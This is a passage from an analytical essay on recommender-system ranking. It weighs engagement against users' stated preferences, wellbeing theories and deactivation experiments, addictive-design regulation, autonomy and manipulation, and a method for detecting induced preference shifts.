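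Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If the platform leaves p at 0 and makes its content interesting for longer, raising q to 8/9, the average session is again 9 items but the benefit is 18 instead of 6. Average session length doesn't distinguish the two changes. Moreishness can also help users, because catchy items may be more enjoyable. If v rises from 3 to 3 + p as the content becomes more moreish, the benefit rises from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, then falls.

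In the model, the thoughtful self decides whether to visit, so retention shows only that the app is better than nothing. The user at p = 0.9 keeps returning for a benefit of 1, although the same platform could provide 10.

CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a note from an AI research centre at Berkeley, summarises an article by Kleinberg and colleagues and concludes that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want. The article's model supports a weaker claim, since Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They suggest that platforms use surveys to find out whether they meet these conditions. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then drops, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down.

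The model contains no data about real users, and it assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones. That is plausible for someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it, but less so for someone who planned to watch a documentary, watched football instead and enjoyed it.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) tested how well a real engagement-based ranking matched what people said they wanted. The study recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported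 what its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility to the other side and how it changed their view of each side.

The team measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers ordinarily vary. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones (0.47 SD), and they made readers angrier (0.27 SD) but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. The algorithm's selection also contained more hostility towards readers' political opponents or allies (0.24 SD) and gave readers a worse opinion of their opponents (0.17 SD).

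People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Predicted engagement was therefore a passable guide to people's stated preferences overall, but a poor one for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increases the time people spend on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had most wanted to see. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards the other. When the team broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without such hostility, instead of at random,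 the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had chosen, while a platform could search many more for civil tweets from the other side. Even so, the audit is good evidence that asking people what they want is not enough by itself to produce a feed that is good for politics.

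People's answers also depend on what they are judging. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to build an ideal feed for an imaginary person, they favoured accuracy and diversity, and they rated these feeds as more satisfying than one built for engagement. The study left out people whose words and behaviour matched, so it can't show how common the mismatch is. People may also choose more virtuously for an imaginary person than for themselves. Still, the contrast with the Twitter audit suggests that someone may sincerely want a diverse feed but say no to most of the individual posts that would make it diverse.

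### Ranking by quality and by surveys

Platforms already use many signals besides engagement. Some are quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, for example as clickbait or spam. Cunningham and colleagues report two experiments in which using such scores reduced activity at first but increased it later. Facebook removed many of them from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the rank of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group's within three months. Platforms usually run tests for one or two weeks, which is short enough to favour the version with less long-term use in both cases.

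Surveys come closer to asking people what they want. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models that predict users' answers to survey questions about individual items. When Facebook added predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

Users' survey answers have serious weaknesses, which is one argument for relying on behaviour. One platform said its predictions of these answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. People often give different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Most also choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A company can try out wordings until it gets answers that justify a decision it has already made. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of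 User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as directly reflecting a user's "true satisfaction", but they are not reliable enough to be treated that way.

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking helps retention. Meta has since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes a model trained on users' answers to "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's older rules marked a video as matching a user's interests, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. With the new model, this rose to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention. So Reels could show people more of what they say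 interests them without losing engagement, though the predicted survey answer is only one of many inputs and boosts or demotes a video modestly.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked users a different question: how likely are you to return to the platform to view more posts like this? Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether people would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve its accuracy. In a 14-day test, ranking posts partly by the predicted likelihood of returning increased sessions per user by 0.03% (± 0.026%) and reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

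Bakhshi and colleagues present this as a more user-centred approach, and the drop in complaints supports them. Yet their question asks people to predict the behaviour the company wants, and a person who can't stop watching might truthfully answer "very likely". The question about worth is closer to the user's own judgement of the video, but it didn't help to predict whether users returned. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention could therefore end up optimising engagement again, through the survey answers.

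Another option is to ask people about the whole feed instead of single items. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described the feed they wanted in an interview. They approved of 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, compared with 50% in the baseline feed, and disapproved of 22%, compared with 28%. Feeds that people specified on a structured form did no better than the baseline, so people seem to need help saying what they want.

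*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test of alternative rankings, none of which aimed to satisfy users' preferences. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The five rankings promoted content such as constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, and reliable news. On average, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale of warmth. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effects of changing the whole service could be larger. The rankings changed time spent very little, but users reported slightly worse experiences, so platforms would need a reason to adopt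 them other than giving users what they want.

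## Wellbeing

A feed can give people what they ask for and still be bad for them, or be good for them even if they complain about it. To tell whether a feed is good for people, a designer needs some idea of what it is for a person's life to go well. Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is morally good or good for someone else. Health is part of wellbeing but probably not all of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Derek Parfit set out this division in an appendix to his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

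### One evening of videos

Suppose a nurse opens a video app at nine in the evening, planning to watch for twenty minutes, call her sister and be asleep by eleven. The videos make her laugh, and she watches until half past twelve. The next day she is tired at work, her sister is a little hurt, and she wishes she had stopped. Did the app serve her well?

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, so three and a half hours of laughter counts as a lot of pleasure. The tired shift reduces the total, and a fair comparison also includes the pleasure she would have had from the phone call. Unless the call and the sleep would have been very pleasant, a hedonist should probably conclude that the app served her well.

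Bentham's arithmetic has the awkward consequence that enough faint pleasure outweighs anything. A barely conscious oyster that lived for long enough would have a better life than a flourishing human who died at eighty. Some hedonists accept this. J. S. Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others, which would let a hedonist rate the call above the clips. Robert Nozick raised a different objection. He imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that it wasn't real. Many people would refuse to plug in, so they seem to care about more than how life feels. Similarly, a viewer who comes to think of a video presenter as a friend feels that they have company, although the presenter isn't really their friend.

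Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. This view became dominant largely because economists found pleasure hard to measure and choices easy to observe. Platforms rely on clicks for much the same reason. Whether the nurse got what she wanted depends on which desires count. At half past ten she repeatedly wanted another video, and each time she got one. If every satisfied desire adds to her wellbeing, the evening was very good for her.

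Parfit argues against simply adding up satisfied desires by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, and severe suffering in anyone who goes without it. The drug is free and never runs out. Someone who starts taking it will have a strong desire satisfied every day, but they have no good reason to start. A feed that keeps creating and then satisfying a desire for one more video is similar, although the videos, unlike the drug, are fun.

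Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. The nurse wants to be good at her job and close to her sister, so on this "global" version the evening was bad for her. However, people may hold global desires because they don't know the alternatives. A man who grew up in a monastery might choose to stay because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener, and a person who has only used one kind of feed might prefer it for the same reason.

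Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The nurse gained neither from her evening, and she missed a conversation with her sister because of it. Critics call such lists elitist, since they seem to imply that lectures are good for people who hate them. One reply, which Parfit discussed in the same appendix, is a hybrid theory in which the listed goods benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. Under this theory, a designer would not help the nurse by replacing the comedy with lectures that bored her, but might help by putting her sister's latest post at the top.

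### Matching instruments to accounts

A team that picks a questionnaire also picks a side in this disagreement, often without noticing.

| Instrument | Closest account | Likely result for the nurse's evening | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood questions by text message during the day | Pleasant experience | "Happy" at ten o'clock | Regret, and how she would have felt without the app |
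| "How satisfied are you with your life?" | Satisfied desires, in the global version | Almost no change | Which evening, or which app, made a difference |
| "Was this time well spent?" or "Do you regret it?" | Satisfied desires, for one session | Poor, if she answers the next morning | Pleasure at the time |
| Contact with friends and family | Objective goods | A missed call | Whether the contact is warm |
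| Hours of sleep | Objective goods, if health is one | About an hour and a half lost | Whether the evening was worth it |

Life-satisfaction scales are popular with social scientists, and people often treat life satisfaction as a fourth theory of wellbeing. Plant (2020) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that it is indistinguishable from the global desire theory, because in both cases individuals decide what makes their own lives go well. If that is right, the scale suits a team that accepts that theory. But it is an insensitive test of a ranking, because a job, a marriage or a back injury affects the answer much more than a feed does.

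Regret questions relate more directly to the product, but the answers depend heavily on timing. The nurse might have called the evening well spent at midnight and a waste at seven in the morning. Her answer might also reflect guilt she has learned to feel about screens rather than any effect the videos had on her. A team could ask at both times and treat a large gap between the answers as a warning sign.

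Even "mood" covers several things. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues that the label "hedonism" conflates distinct ideas of happiness, including tranquillity, a high balance of pleasure over pain, and a stable emotional condition. A fast, funny feed could easily raise amusement and lower tranquillity, so the result of a test might depend on whether the question is about laughing or feeling calm.

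The largest experiments have mostly measured feelings. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked people how much of the time during the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The answers ran from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). The team reversed the scores for depression and anxiety, so that higher always meant better, and averaged the three on a common scale. The three answers were fairly consistent with each other (a reliability of about 0.79). The index suits a hedonist account of wellbeing, but it relies on people's memory of four weeks, and it would not show that someone had made a friend or lost touch with one.

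### Paying people to leave

The best evidence on how social media affects mood comes from studies that pay a random group of people to stop using a service. Simple correlations between use and mood are hard to interpret, because unhappy people may use their phones differently. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates erred in unpredictable directions compared with the results of their experiment.

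*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of about 1,700 people, some of whom deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left scored about 0.09 SD higher on an index of subjective wellbeing. They spent less time online and more time seeing friends and family and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. A hedonist can read the wellbeing result as a modest success, but an objective list theorist would also have to weigh the extra time with friends and family against the lost knowledge of the news.

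The later study was about twenty times larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. A random 27% received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Because everyone spent some time away, both groups knew they were in a deactivation study, so the six-week group was less likely to report feeling better merely because they thought the researchers expected it. The study therefore measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

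| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the index of happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| p-value considered alone | below 0.01 | 0.016 |
| After correcting for the many outcomes tested | still below 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Where the freed phone time went | Mostly to other apps | Entirely to other apps |
| Who seemed to benefit most | People over 35 | Women aged 18 to 24 |

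The Instagram result missed the 0.05 threshold the team had set in advance, so it is suggestive at best. The differences between groups in the last row came from analyses the team had not planned, so they need to be replicated.

An effect of 0.060 SD is small, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues cite an average gain of 0.27 SD from psychological interventions, so leaving Facebook did a little over a fifth as much. Republicans in the sample scored 0.48 SD higher than Democrats after adjustment for other demographics. The small effect could still matter, because leaving Facebook is free, unlike therapy, and a few people may benefit much more than the average.

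The real effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate. The final survey ran from 4 to 18 November, after the accounts had come back on, and it asked about the previous four weeks. Someone who answered on the last day was describing two weeks away from the service and two weeks back on it, in the middle of a contested election. This would tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups. Participants also had to be willing to leave for $25 a week, which may have excluded the most compulsive users. The study included no one under 18, although much of the public argument is about teenagers. Each participant left while their friends stayed. If a whole school left together, its pupils might lose less contact, and so benefit more, than a pupil who left alone.

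Meta researchers took part in this study, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

### The service, the interface and the ranking

Deactivating an account removes the ranked feed along with birthday reminders, arguments with relatives, notifications and advertising. The effects of deactivation therefore don't show which part of the platform does the damage. Platform operators need to identify that part, because few of them are considering shutting the platform down.

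When Facebook spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005, students' mental health got worse, according to a 2022 study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that Allcott and colleagues discuss. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a ranked feed did not cause the harm, and better ranking might not have helped the students. They may have suffered from comparing themselves with classmates, which a list of friends' profiles makes easy.

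The Instagram experiment comes a little closer to isolating the product's effect. Participants spent all the freed time on other apps on the same phone, so any improvement probably came from differences between Instagram and those apps. But those differences include Instagram's pictures, social circle and advertising as well as its ranking.

Individual interface features are easier to test than a whole service. A company could randomly assign users to one of four versions of an app, with autoplay on or off and with either the old ranking or a new one that gives less weight to predicted viewing time. Comparing the four groups would show the effect of autoplay, the effect of the ranking, and whether the two reinforce each other, as they might if autoplay does harm mainly when the next video is hard to resist. The company would have to ask users about their sleep and mood for some months, as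 well as recording their viewing time.

Experiments that change only what people see and then ask how they feel are much rarer than deactivation studies. The Twitter audit described in the last section is one. Its result was mixed even if only feelings count, because the algorithm's tweets left readers angrier but also slightly happier. It measured reactions to single tweets, which may fade within minutes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted much longer, but its users reported slightly worse experiences. Neither result gives much reason to think that changing the ranking alone would recover the 0.060 SD.

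Stray and colleagues add that a recommender's effects are hard to separate from what users create and share. A ranking that put kinder posts first could change what people across a whole network write, and a small test would not detect that change.

### Compulsive use and addictive design

The nurse's problem was that she watched videos for three hours when she had planned not to, rather than that they made her sad. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modelled this self-control problem, and economists have since looked for it in real behaviour.

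Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment on phone use for their 2022 paper *Digital Addiction*. They paid some participants to use social media less for a while, and these people kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Other participants could set limits on their own future screen time. Many did, and the limits cut their use substantially. People with perfect self-control would not need such limits. The researchers put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model. It is evidence that people would like to use social media less, but it doesn't measure how much better their lives would be if they did.

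The 2018 Facebook experiment supports the same conclusion. After a month off Facebook, participants used it much less than before and placed a lower value on access to it. Allcott and colleagues infer that the usual economic measures may overstate what people gain from the service. The month may have broken a habit or taught people that they needed Facebook less than they had thought.

Regulators have taken up wellbeing under the name "addictive design". According to Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026), the European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 focused on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The findings concern the law rather than the science. Only personalised recommendations involve ranking, since the other three are interface features.

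That November, the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, published *Addictive online design* (2026), a review of the evidence on design "aimed at captivating attention and maximising user engagement". It covers the business model that rewards such design, the common features, the psychological mechanisms that make them work, the risks to wellbeing, and what is known about the effectiveness of policies. The Joint Research Centre writes cautiously about harm, referring to problematic uses that "might result" and to "potential risks" to wellbeing, and it sets out gaps and points of debate alongside the evidence.

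Its description also defines a design by its purpose, but the design's effect on people matters more for a norm about wellbeing. The description could include a feature that disrupts no one's sleep and miss one that keeps people up all night but wasn't built for the purpose described.

The word "addictive" is a weak point in the case for regulation. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that opposes the Commission's proposed rules on such features, objects that social media addiction "is not a recognized disorder" and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction. Convocation Research + Design (2026), which supports regulation, concedes in a report published by the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom that "digital addiction" has no agreed definition or diagnostic criteria. The World Health Organization does recognise gaming disorder as a behavioural addiction,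 but that doesn't show that scrolling is one.

ITIF also argues that if "excessive" use makes a feature addictive, then books and television may be addictive too. This is a fair objection to a definition based on time alone, but a weaker one to a definition based on people's own plans. A reader who stays up with a novel and is glad of it has not lost control. The nurse, who decided to stop, tried to and failed, has lost some control, and a reader who did the same with novels every night would have a similar problem. Such a problem matters even without a diagnosis. In practice, a novel differs from a recommender system because it ends, and its author can't rewrite the next chapter during the night to suit a reader who is trying to put it down.

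### Whether a platform should pursue wellbeing at all

Someone could accept all this evidence and still want platforms to leave wellbeing alone. Philosophers have disagreed about what wellbeing is since Plato, and the example of the nurse's evening shows that they would rate the same feed differently. T. M. Scanlon doubts that a theory of wellbeing is available. He argues that it would have to explain what things like good relationships and success in one's aims have in common and how to compare them, which depends so much on context that no theory is likely to do it. A product team is unlikely to succeed where he expects philosophers to fail. It is more likely to pick the account that makes its product look best, such as hedonism for a comedy app.

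The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Scanlon that people do weigh such goods against one another, for instance when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends. A platform likewise weighs two goods when it chooses between a ranking that gives people more laughs and one that gives them more contact with friends, even if it has no theory of how to compare them.

Privacy is the more serious worry. Mood, sleep and loneliness are close to medical information, and many people would not want a video app to have it. Stray and colleagues note that privacy is a reason not to infer that a user may have a particular disease, even when early warning might help. But a company can pursue wellbeing without inferring anything about individuals. It can survey volunteers, as the deactivation studies did, use their answers to choose between two designs, and give everyone the better one.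 This removes much of the privacy objection, though it does not help a particular person in a crisis, and volunteers may differ from other users.

A platform can avoid clear harm without settling philosophers' disagreement about what wellbeing is. For example, a fifteen-year-old might sleep four hours a night because of an app, keep trying to stop using it, become miserable and drop her friends. She is worse off whether wellbeing consists in feeling good, getting what one wants, or having the things on any sensible list of goods. Some philosophers also think that wellbeing may consist in different things for children and adults. If a child's present wishes count for less, the case for protecting her is stronger.

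Avoiding harm is an incomplete norm because a system that follows it still has to rank the remaining content. The Joint Research Centre's *JRC Science for Digital Wellbeing* includes positive outcomes in digital wellbeing, such as digital skills and effective communication, which is already a short objective list. Stray and colleagues warn that society may suffer if a system is designed only for individual wellbeing. The people who left Facebook in 2018, just before an election, felt better but knew less about the news.

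Most use of feeds is very different from the fifteen-year-old's. The nurse has had a pleasant evening that she half regrets, and hedonists and their opponents will continue to disagree about how good it was for her. A modest feature could still help her. The app could ask at nine o'clock how long she wants to stay and, if she says twenty minutes, stop at twenty past. If she then taps "keep watching", the designer has to decide which of her two instructions the app should follow, and measuring her mood will not settle that.

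## Autonomy

The nurse decided both to stop at twenty past nine and to keep watching, so an app can't respect her autonomy simply by doing what she decided. Autonomy means, roughly, governing oneself, and philosophers disagree about what makes a decision a person's own. One inventory listed about 170 sets of ethical guidelines for algorithms by 2020, and autonomy typically appears in them under one name or another. In *Autonomy and Algorithms*, Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025) complain that such guidelines rarely explain what autonomy means, and sort the main accounts of it into freedom of choice, authenticity and responsiveness to reasons.

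### Three accounts and a criticism

On the freedom-of-choice account, people are autonomous if nobody interferes with their choices and they have a decent range of options. A feed can reduce this freedom by showing people what they have opted out of, and increase it by offering things they would not have found on their own. The account's weakness is that a person can choose freely among many options while acting on a motive that somebody else planted.

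Authenticity requires that the desires people act on are their own. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained this in terms of desires about desires. A user may want to watch another video and also wish she didn't want to. On this view, she acts autonomously if she endorses the desire she acts on, so she is not fully autonomous when she spends an evening giving in to an urge she would rather not have. But manipulation can also produce the endorsement. John Christman therefore looks at the desire's history and asks whether the person was able to reflect on it as it developed, and to encourage or resist it.

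On the third account, autonomy depends on whether a person's decisions respond to reasons. A driver following an app's directions passes this test if they would turn back on seeing a flooded road, but not if they would drive into the water. To apply the test, someone has to judge which considerations are good reasons, and people who make that judgement for others can easily become paternalistic.

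Feminist philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie object that traditional accounts of autonomy are too individualistic, because people form their values and sense of self with others. Relational accounts start from these relationships. For example, a deaf teenager in a hearing family might discover videos in sign language through her feed. The videos change what she wants and how she sees herself, and they probably make her better able to run her own life. If so, influence alone does not undermine autonomy.

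The book *Algorithms and Autonomy* also distinguishes local autonomy, roughly control over one decision, from global autonomy, roughly control over one's life. An app that does what the nurse chooses with each tap gives her a lot of local autonomy, but may still leave her with little control over how she spends her evenings.

### One feed, three verdicts

Suppose a bus driver installs a video app and picks cycling and cooking from a list of topics. He lingers on a few clips about trading cryptocurrency, so the system shows him more, most of which feature people who made money. Six months later, he watches these clips every evening, has put some of his savings into trading and is glad he found the subject.

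By the standard of free choice, the driver is autonomous. He can remove the topic with two taps, and the app has thousands of others. He also passes Frankfurt and Dworkin's test, because he endorses his interest in trading. Christman's test is harder to apply. If he learned that the system had promoted the trading clips because viewers like him watch them longest, he might not mind, or he might feel that the interest was not quite his own. He does worst on the reasons account because, although he may be able to weigh evidence, his feed rarely shows him anyone who lost money.

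The accounts also imply different fixes. Replacing a third of the trading clips with clips about losses would give him better reasons to act on, but it would override a choice he made and endorses. A longer list of topics would respect his choices but leave the evidence one-sided.

Rydenfelt and colleagues found the same conflict when they interviewed 11 editors, technologists and other senior people in Finnish news media in 2021. One editor in chief said "who am I to judge" about readers who pick their own content. Another, at a regional paper, said the paper tells readers what they should read and gives them stories they would not have chosen. Several interviewees reconciled the two positions by reasoning that readers who choose a newspaper are asking its editors to choose the stories.

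That is a reasonable defence of a newspaper, which readers can compare with its rivals and stop reading. It is a weaker defence of the driver's app. The app he chose showed cycling and cooking, and he could hardly have agreed in advance to a selection that depended on what he would later linger on. The interviews record how media professionals justify personalisation, so they can't show whether readers feel they have delegated anything.

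### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

A company worried about the driver's savings could try to persuade him by showing him how often traders lose and letting him judge. It could also nudge him, which means presenting a choice so that people tend to pick one option while the others stay open, for example by putting a video about losses at the top. Blocking trading clips would be neither persuasion nor a nudge, because it removes the option.

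Now suppose the company only wants him to watch more. Its system learns that he is most likely to open trading clips after late shifts, when he is tired and worried about money, and sends him notifications then. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that online manipulation works this way, by covertly influencing people through their vulnerabilities. It leads them to act for ends they have not chosen, or for reasons they don't recognise as their own. A nudge can be manipulative too if it depends on the person not noticing it.

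One rough test is whether the influence would still work if users were told the reason for it. Telling a user "We put this first because you are trading with your savings" might work as well as giving no explanation. A message would probably be less effective if it said "We are sending this now because you are tired."

Critics reply that Susser and colleagues' account makes almost any influence on a decision manipulative. Nobody scrolling through a feed knows the weights used to rank it, so every ranking is partly hidden. Requiring that the influence also exploit a weakness narrows the definition, but it still leaves out open manipulation, such as a pop-up telling the driver that his friends will miss him if he closes the app.

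The notification system also has no intentions. It sends messages at those times because doing so has raised the number of clips opened. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) offers an argument that doesn't depend on an intent to manipulate. It holds that autonomy requires people to be able to act for genuine reasons that cohere with their commitments and life plans. According to the article, social media algorithms often make users act for things that are not reasons, and invite them to act on reasons isolated from the rest of their lives. Watching a video merely because it has started to play might be an example of the first effect. The driver's late-night trades would be an example of the second if he was saving for his daughter's education. The article concludes that platforms wrongfully put users' autonomy at risk. The size of that risk depends on how often feeds have these effects,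 which philosophy can't establish.

### Making people easier to please

A system rewarded for engagement over several months can raise its score by finding items that match a person's preferences or by changing those preferences to fit the items. Changing them can increase engagement when some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. The driver's passing curiosity about trading produced less engagement for the app than his present enthusiasm does.

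The feed now satisfies the user's preferences very well, but it helped produce those preferences, so satisfying them can't by itself justify changing him. Parfit's argument about a drug that causes a craving for itself applies here. A user changed in this way has grounds for complaint even if he never complains, because the system was supposed to serve his wants but treated them as an obstacle to its target.

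One reply is that all culture shapes preferences. Parents coax children into liking vegetables, and friends turn one another into football fans. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms influence who people are as well as what they do. Schools do this too, and few people think that schooling wrongs children for this reason alone.

This reply refutes the claim that shaping preferences is always wrong, but not the narrower complaint about selecting preferences because they are easy to satisfy. A music teacher who leads a pupil towards opera makes her harder to please, and can be open about doing so. Advertising is a closer comparison, since advertisers cultivate wants for their own profit, but a billboard can't keep adjusting to one person's reactions. That difference is partly one of degree. A feed that changes tastes as a side effect, without favouring those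 that are easy to satisfy, may wrong nobody, so it matters which changes a given system causes.

### Estimating preference shifts before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to find out before a ranking reaches real users. They note that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice. In their model, a list of numbers u describes a user's preferences at a given moment, and another list x describes an item. The item's value to the user is u · x, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The method then has five steps:

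1. Collect records of the lists that earlier systems offered and the items users chose from them.
2. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices. In the experiments, the chance of choosing an item grows exponentially with its value to the user.
3. Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from that user's history. Since nobody can observe preferences, the training adjusts the estimates until, combined with the rule, they predict the choices users actually made.
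4. Simulate the new ranking. The network estimates the user's preferences, the ranking offers a list, the simulated user picks an item, and the pick joins the history as if it had really happened. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures.
5. Compare the resulting preferences with a baseline of "safe" ones.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude, because people change their tastes for good reasons. The second is the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how preferences would develop if the user could see and consider all existing content. Since no user can do this, Carroll and colleagues substitute the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

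The comparison takes the items a user chose under the new ranking and calculates what they would have been worth to the same user with the baseline preferences:

gap = sum over time of the expected value of (u · x − u_safe · x)

Suppose the driver's preferences for cooking and trading clips began at (0.8, 0.2), and the new ranking moved them to (0.3, 0.9). A pure trading clip, (0, 1), is worth 0.9 to him now but would have been worth 0.2 at the start, a gap of 0.7.

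To discourage such gaps, the training objective adds up the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. All three counted equally in the experiments. The ranking therefore scores highest with items that the user would value under all three.

The test used only simulated users, with data from 10,000 sequences of ten choices. These users drifted towards preferences that were convenient given what they had been shown. Some preferences also made users more predictable and so easier to engage. The researchers compared a short-sighted ranking, which considers only the next choice, with a far-sighted one trained to maximise engagement over time.

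| Ranking | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted ranking got the most engagement and drove users towards one small region of taste. The items they ended up choosing would have had slightly negative value to them at the start. The short-sighted ranking had the same effect, but milder, so a company can't avoid the problem just by ranking short-sightedly.

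The penalty kept users of the far-sighted ranking much closer to both baselines. The penalized ranking's high total is unsurprising, because training optimized for that total. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company would probably disagree.

Those results relied on the simulated users' true preferences. In a more realistic version, the learned model replaced the users during both training and evaluation. The model still put the penalised and unpenalised far-sighted rankings in the right order, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such estimates could badly underestimate the damage.

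It is unknown whether any of this applies to real people. The researchers designed the simulation so that a far-sighted system could gain from shifting preferences, and they acknowledge that real platforms may differ. Real people also change their tastes because they learn about the world, not only because they learn what is on offer.

The random feed is a questionable baseline too. It reflects whatever creators upload, so if most uploads are about trading, drifting towards trading counts as natural. The deaf teenager's new interests might count as suspicious, because a random feed would hardly ever have shown her sign language. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless shifts, and treat a large gap as a reason to investigate. This use is sensible, and much more modest than choosing which ranking to launch by the number alone.

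### A user with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos

Paternalism is interference with people's choices for their own good and without their consent. Stray and colleagues give a hard case for judging how much paternalism is acceptable in a recommender. A user asks for dieting videos that are likely to harm her, and the system can infer that she has an eating disorder.

Refusing her request clearly restricts her freedom of choice, though preventing serious harm might justify that. Whether the request is authentic is harder to judge. Some people with eating disorders hate the urge to restrict their food and would welcome a feed that ignored it. Others identify with the urge and see thinness as an achievement, so by Frankfurt and Dworkin's test the request is their own. Christman would ask how the desire developed, and years of dieting videos may have contributed to it.

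On the reasons account, her autonomy depends on whether she can still give her health its proper weight, and a serious illness can impair that ability. This supports soft paternalism, which protects people from choices they are in no condition to make freely and lets everyone else take their own risks.

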